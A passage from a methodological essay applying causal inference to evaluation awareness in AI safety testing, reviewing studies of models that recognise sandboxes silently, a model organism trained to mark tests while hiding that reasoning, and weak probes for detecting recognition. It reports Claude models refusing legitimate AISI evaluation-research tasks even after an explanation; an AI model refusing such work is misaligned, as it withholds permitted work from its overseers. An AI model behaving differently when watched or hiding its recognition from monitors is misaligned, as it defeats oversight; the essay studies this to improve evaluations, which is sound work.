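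Rolling back can also undermine monotonicity. In the earlier example, the model engages with 60% of tasks in the sandbox. If it refused each attempt independently with a 40% chance and the auditor could try three times, it would engage in the last branch on 1 − 0.4³ = 93.6% of tasks. This is more than the 90% in deployment, so the model would have to engage in the sandbox with some tasks that it would refuse in deployment. A real user may also rephrase a refused request, so an evaluator has to decide whether a unit in deployment is the first request or everything the user tries.

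The any-branch score has the opposite weakness. If the auditor always created three branches, the same model would mention a test in at least one of them in 65.7% of conversations. The more often a model refuses, the more branches it gets, and the more chances it has to mention a test or do something the grader flags. A difference between two models' scores may therefore partly reflect how often each one refuses.

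Averaging over branches reduces both problems but doesn't remove them. The average still understates the first-attempt rate in the invented example, and it gives the auditor's later, adjusted attempts the same weight as the first. An evaluator who wants to know how the model responds to an unadjusted request could report the first branch separately.

Souly and colleagues use different scores for different purposes. To compare their environment with the original Petri, they use the last branch, which they say measures how well the auditor and its tools can find a conversation without signs of recognition. This is reasonable because the score describes the test, not the model's general tendency to suspect it is being tested. Their main plot of test mentions averages over branches. For sabotage they use the most inclusive score, which counts a flag on any branch, so the absence of confirmed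 cases would also hold under the other two scores. That result still covers only what the model did before the auditor cut each branch off.

Later work by Ahlqvist and colleagues shows how much the choice of branch can matter. They switched off rollback in their main experiments, so that each test produced a single conversation to score. In a separate comparison, they switched it on and gave the auditor 235 turns instead of 30. Selecting the branch with the most concerning behaviour gave higher scores for it than single-branch tests did on all three models tested. These branches were also far less realistic than the conversations the auditor had revised for realism. An evaluator searching for the worst behaviour might reasonably choose them, but they would be a poor basis for estimating how often a model misbehaves.

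### Suspicion caused by the environment or the task

Souly and colleagues distinguish two ways a model can recognise a test. Environment-driven recognition comes from flaws in the simulation, such as an implausible user or a fake-looking tool result. Task-driven recognition comes from what the model is asked to do. For example, a request to make an AI model less protective of itself may seem like a test no matter how realistic the files are.

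To separate the two, AISI summarised tasks from records of its own staff's work with Claude Code and ran them through the simulated environment. It then showed models one real and one simulated transcript and asked which was more likely to come from an evaluation. Most did worse than chance, and the best, Opus 4.5 Preview, was right 62% of the time. The real transcripts all came from Sonnet 4.5, while each model's simulated transcripts were its own, so a difference in writing style could have given the other models an extra clue. This makes their poor performance stronger evidence that the simulation is realistic.

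The models could pick out the simulated transcripts that came from the sabotage scenarios, and their explanations often cited the high stakes and sensitive subject matter. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* reports a similar pattern in open-weight models on another set of misconduct scenarios, where task plausibility influenced awareness more than scenario realism did.

Souly and colleagues argue that task-driven recognition may do little harm to an evaluation. The same tasks would probably make the model suspicious in deployment too, so its behaviour in the test would still be a reasonable guide. In terms of principal strata, task-driven recognition produces always-recognising units, while environment-driven recognition produces sandbox-only ones. If the exclusion restriction holds, a cautious response in an always-recognising unit is also how the model would respond in deployment.

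The argument depends on the tasks being the same in both arms, and Souly and colleagues note that models are probably not yet deployed on many of the high-stakes tasks that they test. Their data cover three of the four combinations:

| | Real use | Simulated environment |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coding tasks | AISI staff's records | The same tasks, rerun |
| Sabotage scenarios | No data | The main tests |

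The comparison in the top row shows that the environment is convincing for ordinary work. Applying that result to the bottom row assumes that the environment is equally convincing when the task is sensitive, which it may not be, because the auditor behaves differently in those scenarios. When AISI told the auditor to look for misalignment, it sometimes rewrote a harmless task to make it troubling, such as turning a project on mathematical ability into one about doing students' homework for them. If a model noticed that kind of steering only in the sabotage scenarios, AISI's comparison would attribute some of the suspicion caused by the environment to the task.

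The stratum of a sabotage scenario depends on what the model would do in the empty cell, so the available data cannot show whether a suspicious model is in the sandbox-only or the always-recognising stratum. The case study describes two incidents from real work that come close to supplying the missing observation. Sonnet 4.5 refused to help AISI's researchers reformat the descriptions of their own test scenarios, because it objected to research that uses deception or tests for harmful capabilities. It also refused to edit transcripts so that models would report being in deployment during a test, until a researcher added a file explaining why the work mattered. Opus 4.5 Preview refused the second task even with the explanation. These incidents are anecdotes and involve refusal rather than sabotage, but they show that at least some refusals in AISI's tests have counterparts in ordinary use.

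## A model trained to mark recognised tests: measuring the hidden variable

To work out strata, an evaluator has to know whether the model recognised the test in each run, and the calculations so far have assumed a perfect detector. Real detectors mostly look for statements about testing, which a model can make less often even as it recognises more tests.

UK AISI may have seen this happen when it tested Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's system card for the model reports that Opus 4.6 mentioned being evaluated in 2.3% of interactions, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5. But when AISI asked the models about single interactions, Opus 4.6 identified evaluations 45.5% of the time and Opus 4.5 12.5%. An evaluator who relied on spontaneous mentions would have concluded that the newer model recognised tests much less often.

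The rise from 12.5% to 45.5% may exaggerate the change, because a model can improve on that measure simply by answering "evaluation" more often. AISI also asked the models to pick out the evaluation from a pair of conversations, which avoids this problem, and their accuracy rose only from 72% to 80%. Neither measure shows whether a model was thinking about a test while it worked, because the question itself raises the idea.

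### How silent recognition distorts the estimates

In the invented example of 1,000 units, the model recognises a test in 600 sandbox runs and 100 deployment runs. Suppose its output mentions this in only a random quarter of those runs, 150 in the sandbox and 25 in deployment. Discarding the 150 sandbox runs leaves 850 with 49 cases of misbehaviour, which raises the sandbox rate only from 5.2% to 5.8%. A perfect detector would flag all 600 for removal and give a rate of 10%, still below the true rate of 14.2%. If the quarter is not random, the sandbox rate after discarding could be anywhere from 4.7% to 6.1%.

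The complier formula goes wrong in the other direction:

(5.2 − 14.2) ÷ (0.15 − 0.025) = −72 points

This is four times the true effect of −18 points. The formula attributes the whole gap between the arms to the 125 units where a statement appears only in the sandbox, but three quarters of the gap comes from 375 units where the model recognises the sandbox without saying so. The sandbox changes the model's behaviour in those units too, so the exclusion restriction fails for statements even though it holds for recognition.

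Silent recognition can also look like blocking. If the same always-recognising units produce a statement in both arms, 850 units produce none in either arm, and the evaluator would take these for never-recognising. The sandbox lowers misbehaviour in these 850 units by 7.9 points on average, entirely through recognition.

Missed recognition also makes the bounds too narrow. With a perfect detector, the sandbox runs alone would bound the deployment rate between 4% and 64%, assuming monotonicity and the exclusion restriction. An evaluator who assumed that the 150 statements covered every case of recognition would calculate bounds of 4.9% and 19.9%. The true rate of 14.2% happens to fall between them. If the model misbehaved in deployment on 40% of the sandbox-only units instead of 20%, the true rate would be 24.2%, above the upper bound.

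These errors can be corrected if the evaluator knows how often the detector is wrong. Its hit rate is the share of recognised runs that it flags, and its false-alarm rate is the share of unrecognised runs that it flags. If both rates are the same in the two arms, then

measured difference in recognition = (hit rate − false-alarm rate) × true difference

With a hit rate of 25% and no false alarms, the effect is again −72 × 0.25 = −18 points. If the hit rate is unknown, it must still be at least 15%, because the 150 statements came from at most 1,000 recognised runs. The effect could then be anywhere from −10.8 to −72 points.

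### Training a model to mark recognised tests

Measuring a hit rate requires knowing which silent runs involved recognition. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, tried to make this possible by training a model organism, a model that researchers deliberately give some property in order to study it. Their version of the open-weight model Qwen3.5-27B adds a section sign (§) to its answer when it recognises an evaluation, but avoids mentioning the evaluation in its reasoning.

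Training began with 164,470 synthetic documents about a fictional company, Guild AI, whose X100 models add the sign whenever they believe they are being evaluated. The model learned the rule, but also reasoned at length about whether it was in a test and whether to print the sign.

To remove that reasoning, Donnelly and colleagues collected the model's runs on ten benchmarks and on WildChat, a collection of real conversations between users and chatbots. They used another model to edit out the passages about tests and the sign, then trained their model to imitate the edited runs and to prefer them to the originals. They also used additional pairs to train it to prefer answers with the sign on benchmark questions and answers without the sign on WildChat.

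Across samples from 16 datasets, the share of reasoning passages describing the prompt as a test question fell from 10.1% in the original model to 3.4%, and the share suggesting that the user was testing the model fell from 8.8% to 0.3%.

How often the sign appears depends heavily on the dataset and the system prompt. The first column below is for a prompt that only identifies the model as an X100. The prompts for the other columns add a sentence about the model's situation.

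| Dataset | X100 only | "Undergoing capability evaluation" | "Deployed" for a customer | "Not currently being evaluated" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 99.7% | 99.9% | 98.3% | 0.1% |
| BBH (reasoning problems) | 63.2% | 83.3% | 61.0% | 0.9% |
| StrongREJECT (harmful requests) | 2.6% | 93.9% | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| AgentHarm (harmful tasks with tools) | 0.0% | 6.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Agentic Misalignment (simulated company dilemmas) | 0.2% | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
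| WildChat (real conversations) | 14.8% | 62.1% | 7.6% | 0.2% |

The sign almost never appears on the two agentic datasets, which are the closest to sandbox evaluations, even when the prompt announces an evaluation. Donnelly and colleagues think these datasets differ too much from the training data for the sign to work. Under the X100 prompt, the sign is more common on WildChat than on StrongREJECT. Taken at face value, this would mean that the model classifies real conversations as tests more often than it does prompts from a safety benchmark.

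### Whether the marker is ground truth

The best evidence that the sign reflects recognition comes from an experiment on the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. Donnelly and colleagues compared the original model's activations on prompts such as "You are talking to an AI evaluator" and "You are talking to a real user". Adding the difference to their trained model's activations raised the sign's rate on StrongREJECT from 2.6% to 37.4%, and subtracting it lowered the rate on WildChat from 14.8% to 0.9%. The original model had never learned the rule about the sign, so the sign seems to depend partly on a concept of evaluation that the model had before this training.

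The effects of the system prompt are harder to interpret. On MMLU, telling the model in the system prompt that there is no evaluation makes the sign almost disappear, even though the questions still look like exam questions. The prompt may stop the model from recognising the test. The model may also have learned to link the sign with words about evaluation, in which case the prompt could control the sign without changing what the model recognises.

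How the researchers selected training examples raises another doubt. They kept benchmark runs only if the sign appeared, and WildChat runs only if it didn't. This removed the benchmark questions the model had treated as ordinary requests and the real conversations it had taken for tests. In those cases, whether the model recognised a test didn't match where the prompt came from. Without them, the model may have learned to mark the style of a benchmark rather than its recognition of a test.

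The trained model printed the sign 72.4% of the time on prompts that the original model's reasoning had described as test questions, compared with 16.5% on other prompts. But on prompts where the original model had suspected that the user was testing it, the sign appeared only 10.6% of the time, compared with 23.7% on other prompts. The sign therefore tracks recognition of test questions but not suspicion about the purpose of the request, which is probably what makes a model behave well in a honeypot.

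The sign also does not always match the trained model's own reasoning. Under the X100 prompt, 119 of the 3,457 passages that the researchers checked described a test question, and the sign was missing from 26 of those. Of the 714 cases with the sign, only 93 (13%) included such a description. The training deliberately suppressed such statements, so this percentage does not estimate how often ordinary models mention that they recognise a test.

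The sign is therefore better treated as another imperfect indicator than as ground truth. It is still useful for testing detectors, as long as evaluators recognise that a poor result could come from errors in either the detector or the sign.

### Predicting the marker from internal activations

Donnelly and colleagues tested three ways of detecting recognition from the model's activations. A linear probe measures how far the activations point in a given direction, such as the one separating evaluation prompts from deployment prompts. The Jacobian Lens estimates which words the activations make the model more likely to produce later. An Activation Oracle is a copy of the model trained to answer questions about activations, in this case whether the model believes it is in an evaluation. All three came from the original model, so none used the meaning of the sign.

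They scored each method by its AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen run with the sign gets a higher reading than a randomly chosen run without it. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The methods worked best just before the model began to reason:

| Best version of each method | WildChat | BBH | EvalAwareBench | Triggers | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0.794 | 0.850 | 0.512 | 0.527 | 0.661 |
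| Jacobian Lens | 0.821 | 0.777 | 0.657 | 0.516 | 0.717 |
| Activation Oracle | 0.562 | 0.716 | 0.702 | 0.517 | 0.632 |

On EvalAwareBench and Triggers, which contain harmful requests with added hints of a test, the best probe does little better than chance. On BBH, the first word of the prompt alone predicts the sign with an AUC of 0.973, so BBH is not a fair test of the methods. The medians are also somewhat too high, because the researchers picked the best of ten probes and 22 versions of the lens after seeing the results. Probes based on neutral directions, unrelated to evaluation, had a 95th-percentile score of 0.692, which is higher than the best real probe's score.

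Part of the failure may come from randomness. Donnelly and colleagues labelled each prompt from a single run because the overall rate of the sign was stable when they ran the same prompts eight times. But the overall rate can be stable even when individual prompts change label between runs, and their figures allow a rough check. On 200 EvalAwareBench prompts, the rate averaged 11.9%, with a standard deviation of 1.9 points between runs. The standard deviation would be zero if each prompt always got the same label, and about 2.3 points if every prompt had an 11.9% chance of getting the sign in each run. Many of these prompts therefore probably get the sign in some runs and not in others.

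A reading taken before the model writes anything is the same in every run of a prompt, so it cannot predict differences between those runs. When those runs differ in whether the model recognises the test, even a perfect measure of the probability of recognition for each prompt would have an AUC below 1. On BBH the standard deviation was only 1.1 points, compared with the 3.4 expected by chance, so the labels there are more stable.

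Suppose such a detector flags 66% of recognised runs and 34% of unrecognised ones, which is roughly what an AUC of 0.72 implies if the readings in both groups follow bell curves of the same width. In the invented example, discarding the flagged sandbox runs would remove more than half of the 1,000 and raise the misbehaviour rate only from 5.2% to 6.5%. The complier formula would give −56 points. Multiplying that by 0.32, the difference between the two flagging rates, would restore the correct −18.

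The correction fails if the error rates differ between the arms. If the false-alarm rate were 34% in the sandbox but 20% in deployment, the corrected estimate would be about −10 points. The error rates could easily differ with a probe that reacts to prompt format, because sandbox tasks tend to look more like benchmarks.

### Separating test prompts from recognised runs

Good results on a related task can make probes look more useful for this purpose than they are. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* built a probe for each of its six open-weight models from 16 pairs of short prompts. In each pair, one prompt mentioned an evaluator or a test and the other mentioned a real user. At the best layer, each probe separated prompts in MASK, a benchmark of honesty under pressure, from WildChat prompts with an AUC above 0.7. For the Olmo models, some of this separation existed before instruction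 training.

Each model then answered 1,000 MASK prompts three times, and another model scored the answers for signs that the answering model knew it was in a test. At least 93.9% of each model's answers showed none. The correlation between these scores and the probe readings never exceeded 0.19 in absolute value at any layer of any model.

This figure exaggerates the disagreement. When 6% of answers contain any sign of recognition, even a probe that ranked all of those answers first would have a rank correlation of only about 0.4. For the model with the lowest rate, 0.17%, the maximum would be about 0.07. A comparison with random directions avoids this problem, but the probes did little better on it. For four of the six models, at least one random direction had a higher correlation than the probe.

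When the researchers pushed the activations of three of the models in the probes' evaluation direction, the average score for signs of recognition rose by 0.2 to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 3. So a direction can influence statements about testing and still poorly predict which answers will contain them.

All the MASK prompts come from a test, so the correlation measures differences within the sandbox arm. Stratum analysis relies on these differences because it divides sandbox runs into recognised and unrecognised ones. Separating MASK from WildChat is much easier because the two collections also differ in topic, style and length.

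Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) show in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* that results on the easier task can be misleading. They asked 37 open-weight models to classify conversations as evaluation or deployment. One version of Gemma 2 had an AUC of 0.676 on a standard set. Its AUC fell to 0.508 on prompts where a benchmark format no longer indicated an evaluation purpose, which shows that it had mostly been recognising the format.

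### Inferring recognition from several indicators

If no single indicator is reliable, an analyst might combine several. *Fully Latent Principal Stratification With Measurement Models* (Lee, Sales and colleagues, 2023) describes how to do this in randomised trials. "Fully latent" means that the analyst cannot observe the post-treatment variable directly in either arm and has to infer it from indicators.

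Lee and colleagues' example is a trial of mathematics software in which some students could get hints and error messages while they worked and others got feedback later. Immediate feedback had made little or no difference to test scores, perhaps because students received too little of it. The researchers used records from 298 problem parts to estimate each student's tendency to receive feedback, and analysed 804 students across the two groups.

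The simplest version of the model has three parts. The first links the hidden tendency, η, to each indicator:

probability that indicator j is positive = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(η + dⱼ))

Here dⱼ reflects how readily that indicator turns positive for everyone. The second part predicts η from characteristics measured before treatment, such as earlier test scores. This is necessary because the indicators exist only for students who had immediate feedback. The third part lets the treatment effect vary with the tendency:

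effect of treatment at η = τ₀ + τ₁η

The model fits all three parts together, so the estimated effect reflects the uncertainty about η. In the trial, the estimated effect was no larger for students who would receive more feedback, so a shortage of feedback was probably not the explanation.

No published sandbox evaluation appears to have used this method. In such an evaluation, η could be how strongly a task leads the model to recognise the sandbox. The indicators could be statements in the model's reasoning, probe readings and its answers to questions after the task. The slope τ₁ would show whether the sandbox suppresses more of the model's misbehaviour on tasks where it recognises the sandbox more readily.

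An evaluator has an advantage over Lee and colleagues because the indicators are available in both arms. But separating sandbox-only units from always-recognising ones requires a second hidden variable for recognition in deployment. Each indicator must also measure the same thing in both arms, which a probe that reacts to tidy formatting would not do.

The method also assumes that the indicators are related to the outcome only through η. A statement about testing in the model's reasoning may violate this, because the model's later output depends on what it has already written. Writing "this may be a test" could make it more cautious than silent recognition would. If the indicator is instead an answer to a question asked after the run, the outcome may affect it, because a model that has just misbehaved may call the situation a test to excuse itself.

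Another assumption is local independence, meaning that the indicators are unrelated once η is known. Questions that ask nearly the same thing violate it. *EvalDetectBench*, for example, averages a judge's answers to questions from a partly redundant pool of 20. Suppose that 60% of runs involve recognition and that each of five questions flags 66% of recognised runs and 34% of unrecognised ones. For a run with five positive answers, a model that assumes independence would calculate a 98% probability of recognition, even if the five were really the same question in different words and the correct probability was only 74%.

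Lee and colleagues' models also have a single hidden variable, but recognition may involve more than one. The section sign was associated with the original model's descriptions of test questions but not with its suspicion of the user. Zhuang and Aranguri found that Qwen3-32B refused much more often when it suspected a safety test than when it suspected a capability test. If these suspicions affect behaviour differently, a single score mixes them. Nayan and colleagues found that only one of 15 correlations between different measures of evaluation awareness was significant. This is weaker evidence because it compares models, and the measures could still agree across runs of one model.

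The amount of data may also be a problem. Lee and colleagues' simulations recovered the correct effects with little bias, but they used 50 to 200 indicators per student, of which 60% were available. The simulated data also met the model's assumptions by design, and background characteristics predicted half of the variation in η. An evaluator might have five indicators for a run. Repeating each task many times would provide more data, but if the model never mentions that it recognises the test, the extra runs will not add any statements of recognition.

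Different versions of the measurement model gave nearly identical results in the mathematics trial. This is only limited reassurance, because they all used the same records and assumed a single tendency. The hidden variable, η, is whatever the indicators have in common, so if they all respond to exam style, η will measure that style instead of recognition. Adding more such indicators would only make the estimate of exam style more precise.

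Donnelly and colleagues' model would allow a first test of the method. An analyst could fit the principal stratification model without the section sign, then check whether the estimated η predicts the sign in new runs. Success would show that the method can recover a hidden response to exam-like questions, but it would provide little evidence about agentic sandboxes, where the sign almost never appears.

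## Telling a model it is being tested: direct effects and opposite reactions

Detectors such as those Donnelly and colleagues tested are unreliable, so an evaluator might try to cause recognition instead of waiting for it. The simplest way is to run the same prompts with and without a sentence telling the model that they are a test, and compare the answers. Both arms are tests, so the comparison does not measure the effect of a sandbox. But it might measure the effect of recognition, as a flu trial measures the effect of a shot by encouraging some patients to get one.

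### A bet about giraffes

Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026), in *Value Leakage*, ran this experiment as part of a study of whether models' own values bias their answers. In one task, the user asks for an estimate that is hard to check, such as the number of black spots on all living giraffes. The user also mentions a bet with a friend. If the estimate exceeds a certain threshold, they will donate to a good cause, and otherwise to a bad one. A second version swaps the two causes. The threshold is the model's median answer when there is no bet, so a model that ignored the bet would land on the good side half the time. The measure of bias is

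bias = 2 × (share of answers on the good side − 0.5)

A bias of 0 means the bet makes no difference on average, and a bias of 1 means every answer is on the good side. Each model answered nine such questions 100 times in each version. Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had a bias of about 0.8, so about 90% of their answers were on the good side. GPT-5.6 had the lowest bias of the frontier models, at 0.16, with 58% of its answers on the good side.

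Betley and colleagues then repeated the experiment on some of the models, adding a sentence at the start of the prompt that described it as part of an evaluation of the model's behaviour. For almost all of these models, the sentence reduced the bias and increased verbalised recognition. The bias almost disappeared for Claude Opus 4.7 at its maximum reasoning setting and fell below zero for Gemini 3.1 Pro, meaning that more than half of Gemini's answers landed on the bad side.

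Without the sentence, most models rarely mentioned a test, although Kimi and Qwen models did so in a substantial share of runs. For the closed models, the researchers mostly had only summaries of the reasoning, which can omit such mentions. For Opus 4.8, they found clear mentions in 2.6% of summaries and 5.1% of full reasoning texts. Many models did describe the bet as an attempt to manipulate the answer, but the judge did not count that as recognising a test.

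Betley and colleagues conclude that silent recognition probably does not cause the bias, because a model that already knew it was in a test would not react to being told. In terms of strata, telling the model it is in a test should change nothing if every run is always-recognising. This argument relies on the exclusion restriction, but being told could also affect a model that already suspects a test, for instance by drawing its attention to the bet as the likely trick.

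### When the complier formula applies

If we treat the sentence telling a model it is being tested as an encouragement to recognise the test, the complier formula gives the sentence's effect on good-side answers in the runs where it changes whether the model recognises the test. The formula assumes that the sentence affects answers only through recognition and never stops the model from recognising a test it would otherwise have recognised.

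An evaluator can check those two conditions against the data. If answers change only in runs where recognition changes, the share of good-side answers cannot change by more than the share of runs with recognition does. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, good-side answers fell from about 90% to below 50%, so recognition would have to rise by more than 40 percentage points. With a smaller rise, the formula would give an effect of more than 100 points, which is impossible for a yes-or-no outcome.

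A more detailed check uses both recognition and outcome. Under the same two conditions, any run that shows no recognition with the sentence would also show none without it, and would have the same outcome. Runs without recognition that have a given outcome therefore cannot be more common with the sentence than without it. The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) covers such constraints as instrumental variable inequalities. Passing the checks doesn't prove the assumptions, but failing them by more than chance shows that at least one is false.

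*Value Leakage* also contains indirect evidence against the exclusion restriction. Betley and colleagues tried the system prompt from Anthropic's public chat product, which if anything suggests ordinary use, and it cut the bias by more than half for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. So for Opus 4.7, the bias fell both when the prompt announced a test and when it made the setting look more like deployment. A plain request not to give a biased answer had little effect on Opus 4.7 but reduced the bias of Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. Text around a question can evidently change these answers without announcing a test, and the test sentence may work partly in the same way.

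### Refusals that change without a statement

We can test the exclusion restriction directly by looking at units whose recognition is the same with or without the announcement. If the announcement still changes their outcomes, it must affect them through something other than recognition. *Semiparametric Localized Principal Stratification Analysis with Continuous Strata* gives the general version of this argument.

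*Verbalized vs Behavioral Eval-Awareness in Frontier and Frontier-Adjacent Reasoning Models* (Jonnalagadda, 2026), an independent draft report, contains the data for such a test. The experiments compared a neutral system prompt with one that announced an evaluation and said the response would be reviewed by safety researchers and compared with behaviour in deployment. Each model answered every prompt once under each system prompt. A second model then searched the reasoning for statements about being tested. The outcome was whether the tested model refused.

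Sorting the safety prompts by stated recognition in the two runs gives these results:

| Model | Recognition stated | Prompts | Change in refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | In neither run | 65 | −22 (−34 points) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Only with the announcement | 10 | −4 (−40 points) |
| Qwen3-235B | In neither run | 92 | +20 (+22 points) |
| Qwen3-235B | Only with the announcement | 100 | +20 (+20 points) |

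The announcement changed refusals about as much where the model never mentioned a test as where it began to mention one. Jonnalagadda does not apply the complier formula, but the counts show what would happen. For Opus 4.7, refusals fell by 26 out of 75, or 34.7 points, while stated recognition rose from none to 10, or 13.3 points. The formula gives

−34.7 ÷ 0.133 = −260 points

which is impossible. The more detailed check fails too. Opus 4.7 complied without mentioning a test on 49 prompts with the announcement and on at most 33 without it.

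For Qwen3-235B, refusals rose by about 20 points and stated recognition by about 49, so the formula gives +41 points. This is about twice the 20-point change in the prompts it is supposed to describe, because the formula also attributes to those prompts the change that occurred where the model did not state recognition. An evaluator who had only the totals might accept the estimate, since +41 is a possible value.

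Under the strict definition used in the table, the judge that searched for statements found only 38% of those that human readers had found in a sample of 166 runs. Under a looser definition, it found all of them. For Opus 4.7, however, the judge found recognition in only 24 of the 300 runs with the announcement, across all subjects, under the looser definition, compared with 19 under the strict one. Even if all five extra cases were among the 75 safety prompts, the formula would give −173 points.

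The exclusion restriction therefore fails for Opus 4.7's stated recognition in this experiment, but it could still hold for recognition itself. If Opus 4.7 believed the announcement every time, usually without saying so, and never suspected a test under the neutral prompt, recognition would rise by 100 points and its effect on refusals would be −34.7 points.

The evidence for Qwen3-235B is weaker because its groups are based on single runs. If the model refuses quickly, the run may contain too little reasoning to mention a test. Keeping only the runs with no mention would then select for refusals, an example of the luck Zhang describes in comparisons of paired runs. This could explain some of the 22-point rise. The same objection does not apply to the total fall for Opus 4.7, which includes all 75 prompts.

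Another experiment in the draft used the same announcement on 125 prompts from the same safety collection and found no change in Opus 4.7's refusal rate, with a 95% interval of −10 to +13 points. Jonnalagadda says that prompts on other subjects diluted the effect in that experiment, but this figure covers only the safety prompts. In a later, pre-registered experiment with 297 prompts from a different collection, the refusal rate fell by 6.7 points for Opus 4.7 and rose by 5.4 for Qwen3-235B, and both intervals exclude zero. The evidence that the two models react in opposite directions is therefore stronger than the evidence for the large effects in the table.

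The wording of the announcement is one likely direct route, since telling a model that someone will compare its response with its behaviour in deployment could work as an instruction to behave as it would there. Jonnalagadda tested the three parts of the announcement separately on the 297 prompts. No single part had a detectable effect on behaviour, but their estimated effects added up to roughly the effect of the whole. The bare claim that this was an evaluation did, however, make Qwen3-235B mention a test 13 times as often, while Opus 4.7 mentioned tests more often only when it received all three parts.

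Models trained to react to tests provide stronger evidence that behaviour can change without the model stating that it recognises a test. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (ICML 2026 workshop), Montoya, Haskins and Adams used models trained to add type hints (labels for the kind of data code expects) to Python code more often in tests than in deployment. They resampled parts of the reasoning until it contained no detected statement of recognition. A gap of 7.0 percentage points between test and deployment remained in a Nemotron model, and a gap of 65.3 points remained in a smaller Qwen3.5 model.

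Montoya and colleagues also found that probes could still distinguish tests from deployment in text generated after the statements were gone, with AUCs of 0.81 and 0.71, so these models probably still recognised the tests. Like the results for Opus 4.7, the remaining gaps are evidence against the exclusion restriction for statements, but not necessarily against the one for recognition. The gaps also come from models built to behave differently in tests, so they do not show how large such gaps are in ordinary models.

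### Does the announcement ever reduce recognition?

The complier formula also requires monotonicity, which here means that the announcement never prevents recognition. Jonnalagadda's counts give little sign of violations. Opus 4.7 did not mention a test in any of its 300 runs with the neutral prompt, so there was no stated recognition for the announcement to remove. For Qwen3-235B, the two groups in the table account for 192 of 200 prompts, which leaves at most eight where the model mentioned a test only under the neutral prompt. The overall rates of mentioning a test, about 4% with the neutral prompt and 53% with the announcement, suggest about two such prompts, and those could be chance differences between separate runs.

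Monotonicity could hold for whether a model recognises a test but fail for whether it mentions one, because announcing the test could make the model less likely to mention it. A model may remark that a prompt looks artificial when it has to work this out, but not when the prompt's first line already says so. The rate of such remarks could fall furthest in models that often mention tests without any announcement, such as the Kimi and Qwen models in *Value Leakage*. An evaluator using these models should compare the rates with and without the announcement for each question, not only on average.

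### Do outcomes all move the same way?

Monotonicity concerns recognition, so the opposite shifts in refusals do not violate it. Stated recognition rose in both Opus 4.7 and Qwen3-235B, while refusals fell in one and rose in the other. The complier formula allows outcomes to move in either direction, and it would give a negative average effect for one model and a positive one for the other. The opposite shifts do rule out a single correction for all models, such as assuming that a model refuses more often whenever it recognises a test.

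Outcomes may also move in both directions within one model. Jonnalagadda reports that the announcement raised Qwen3-235B's refusals by 5.7 points on prompts that test alignment and lowered them by 6.4 points on prompts that test capabilities. The analysis was exploratory and used about a hundred prompts, and the interval for the increase includes zero. If the pattern is real, the two effects nearly cancel, and an evaluator who looked only at the average would conclude that the announcement had no effect.

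One possible reason for the opposite reactions is that models respond to the kind of test they think they are in, as Zhuang and Aranguri found with Qwen3-32B. If an announcement suggests a safety test on some prompts and a capability test on others, it could make the model more likely to recognise a test on all of them, while raising refusals on some and lowering them on others.

Estimates of how many runs a prompt influences also depend on assumptions about direction. In *Value Leakage*, a bias of 0.8 means that 90% of answers land on the good side of the bet, compared with 50% if the bet has no effect. If the bet influenced only runs that would otherwise have landed on the bad side, it influenced 40% of all runs. Betley and colleagues find this implausible, since the bet would have to affect exactly those runs. They assume instead that it influences runs regardless of where they would have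 landed, which means it influenced 80% of runs, half of which would have been on the good side anyway.

Both counts assume that the bet never moves an answer from the good side to the bad side. Gemini 3.1 Pro's result with the test sentence shows that it sometimes can. If the sentence had only made the model ignore the bet, the bias would have been zero. Instead, the bias was negative, which means that the bet moved some answers to the bad side, perhaps because the model overcorrected to avoid appearing biased.

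### An announcement is not a sandbox

Even a valid complier estimate would apply only to the runs in which the announcement changes whether the model recognises the test. A sandbox with stale files or an implausible user may trigger recognition in different runs, and the model may react differently to a clue it finds than to a fact it is told.

Jonnalagadda's second experiment suggests that announcements and test-like prompts can have quite different effects. It used prompts that another research group had labelled as either written for evaluation or taken from real use. All six models refused the evaluation prompts more often, by 7.5 to 13 percentage points. Adding the announcement changed each model's overall refusal rate by no more than 1.5 points. The comparison between the two kinds of prompt isn't causal, because they also differ in subject and in how much harm they involve. But an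 evaluator who relied on the announcement to estimate how models react to tests would have found almost no effect on these prompts.

### What editing the reasoning estimates

Montoya and colleagues' method of removing statements from the reasoning is a form of mediation analysis, which separates a treatment's direct effect from the indirect effect that passes through an intermediate variable. Here that variable is a statement of recognition. Both effects are defined using what a unit would do in the sandbox if its statement were as it would have been in deployment. This outcome is not observed in either arm, but editing the reasoning may produce it.

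Principal stratification does not involve hypothetical changes to the intermediate variable. *Multiply robust estimation of causal effects under principal ignorability* (2020) describes this as a basic difference from mediation analysis, which requires a variable on which one could intervene. In a trial, nobody can set whether a patient dies without doing something else to the patient. It is comparatively easy to delete a sentence about being tested from a model's reasoning, but not to remove the model's recognition that it is being tested.

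The two approaches also describe different units. As *Bayesian Methods for Multiple Mediators* (2019) explains, a principal effect applies to a subgroup, while natural direct and indirect effects are averages over the whole population. The first invented example shows how they fit together. Its 500 sandbox-only units misbehave 2% of the time in the sandbox and 20% in deployment. Now suppose that the model states its recognition every time, and that deleting the statements in the sandbox would raise misbehaviour in those units from 2% to 12%. This figure is invented too. The principal effect of −18 points then splits into two parts:

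- 2% − 12% = −10 points through the statement
- 12% − 20% = −8 points by other routes

Sandbox-only units are half of the total, and the effects in the other strata are zero. Over all 1,000 units, the indirect effect is therefore −5 points and the direct effect is −4, for an overall effect of −9. *Disentangling Causal Mechanisms in Conjoint Experiments Using Mediation* (2026) derives the general rule that the indirect effect is a weighted combination of effects in the strata where the intermediate variable changes, while the direct effect depends on all the strata.

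In this example the sandbox has a direct effect only in the sandbox-only units, so the never-recognising and always-recognising units show no effect. Finding no effect in units whose recognition stays the same therefore does not prove that the sandbox has no direct effect.

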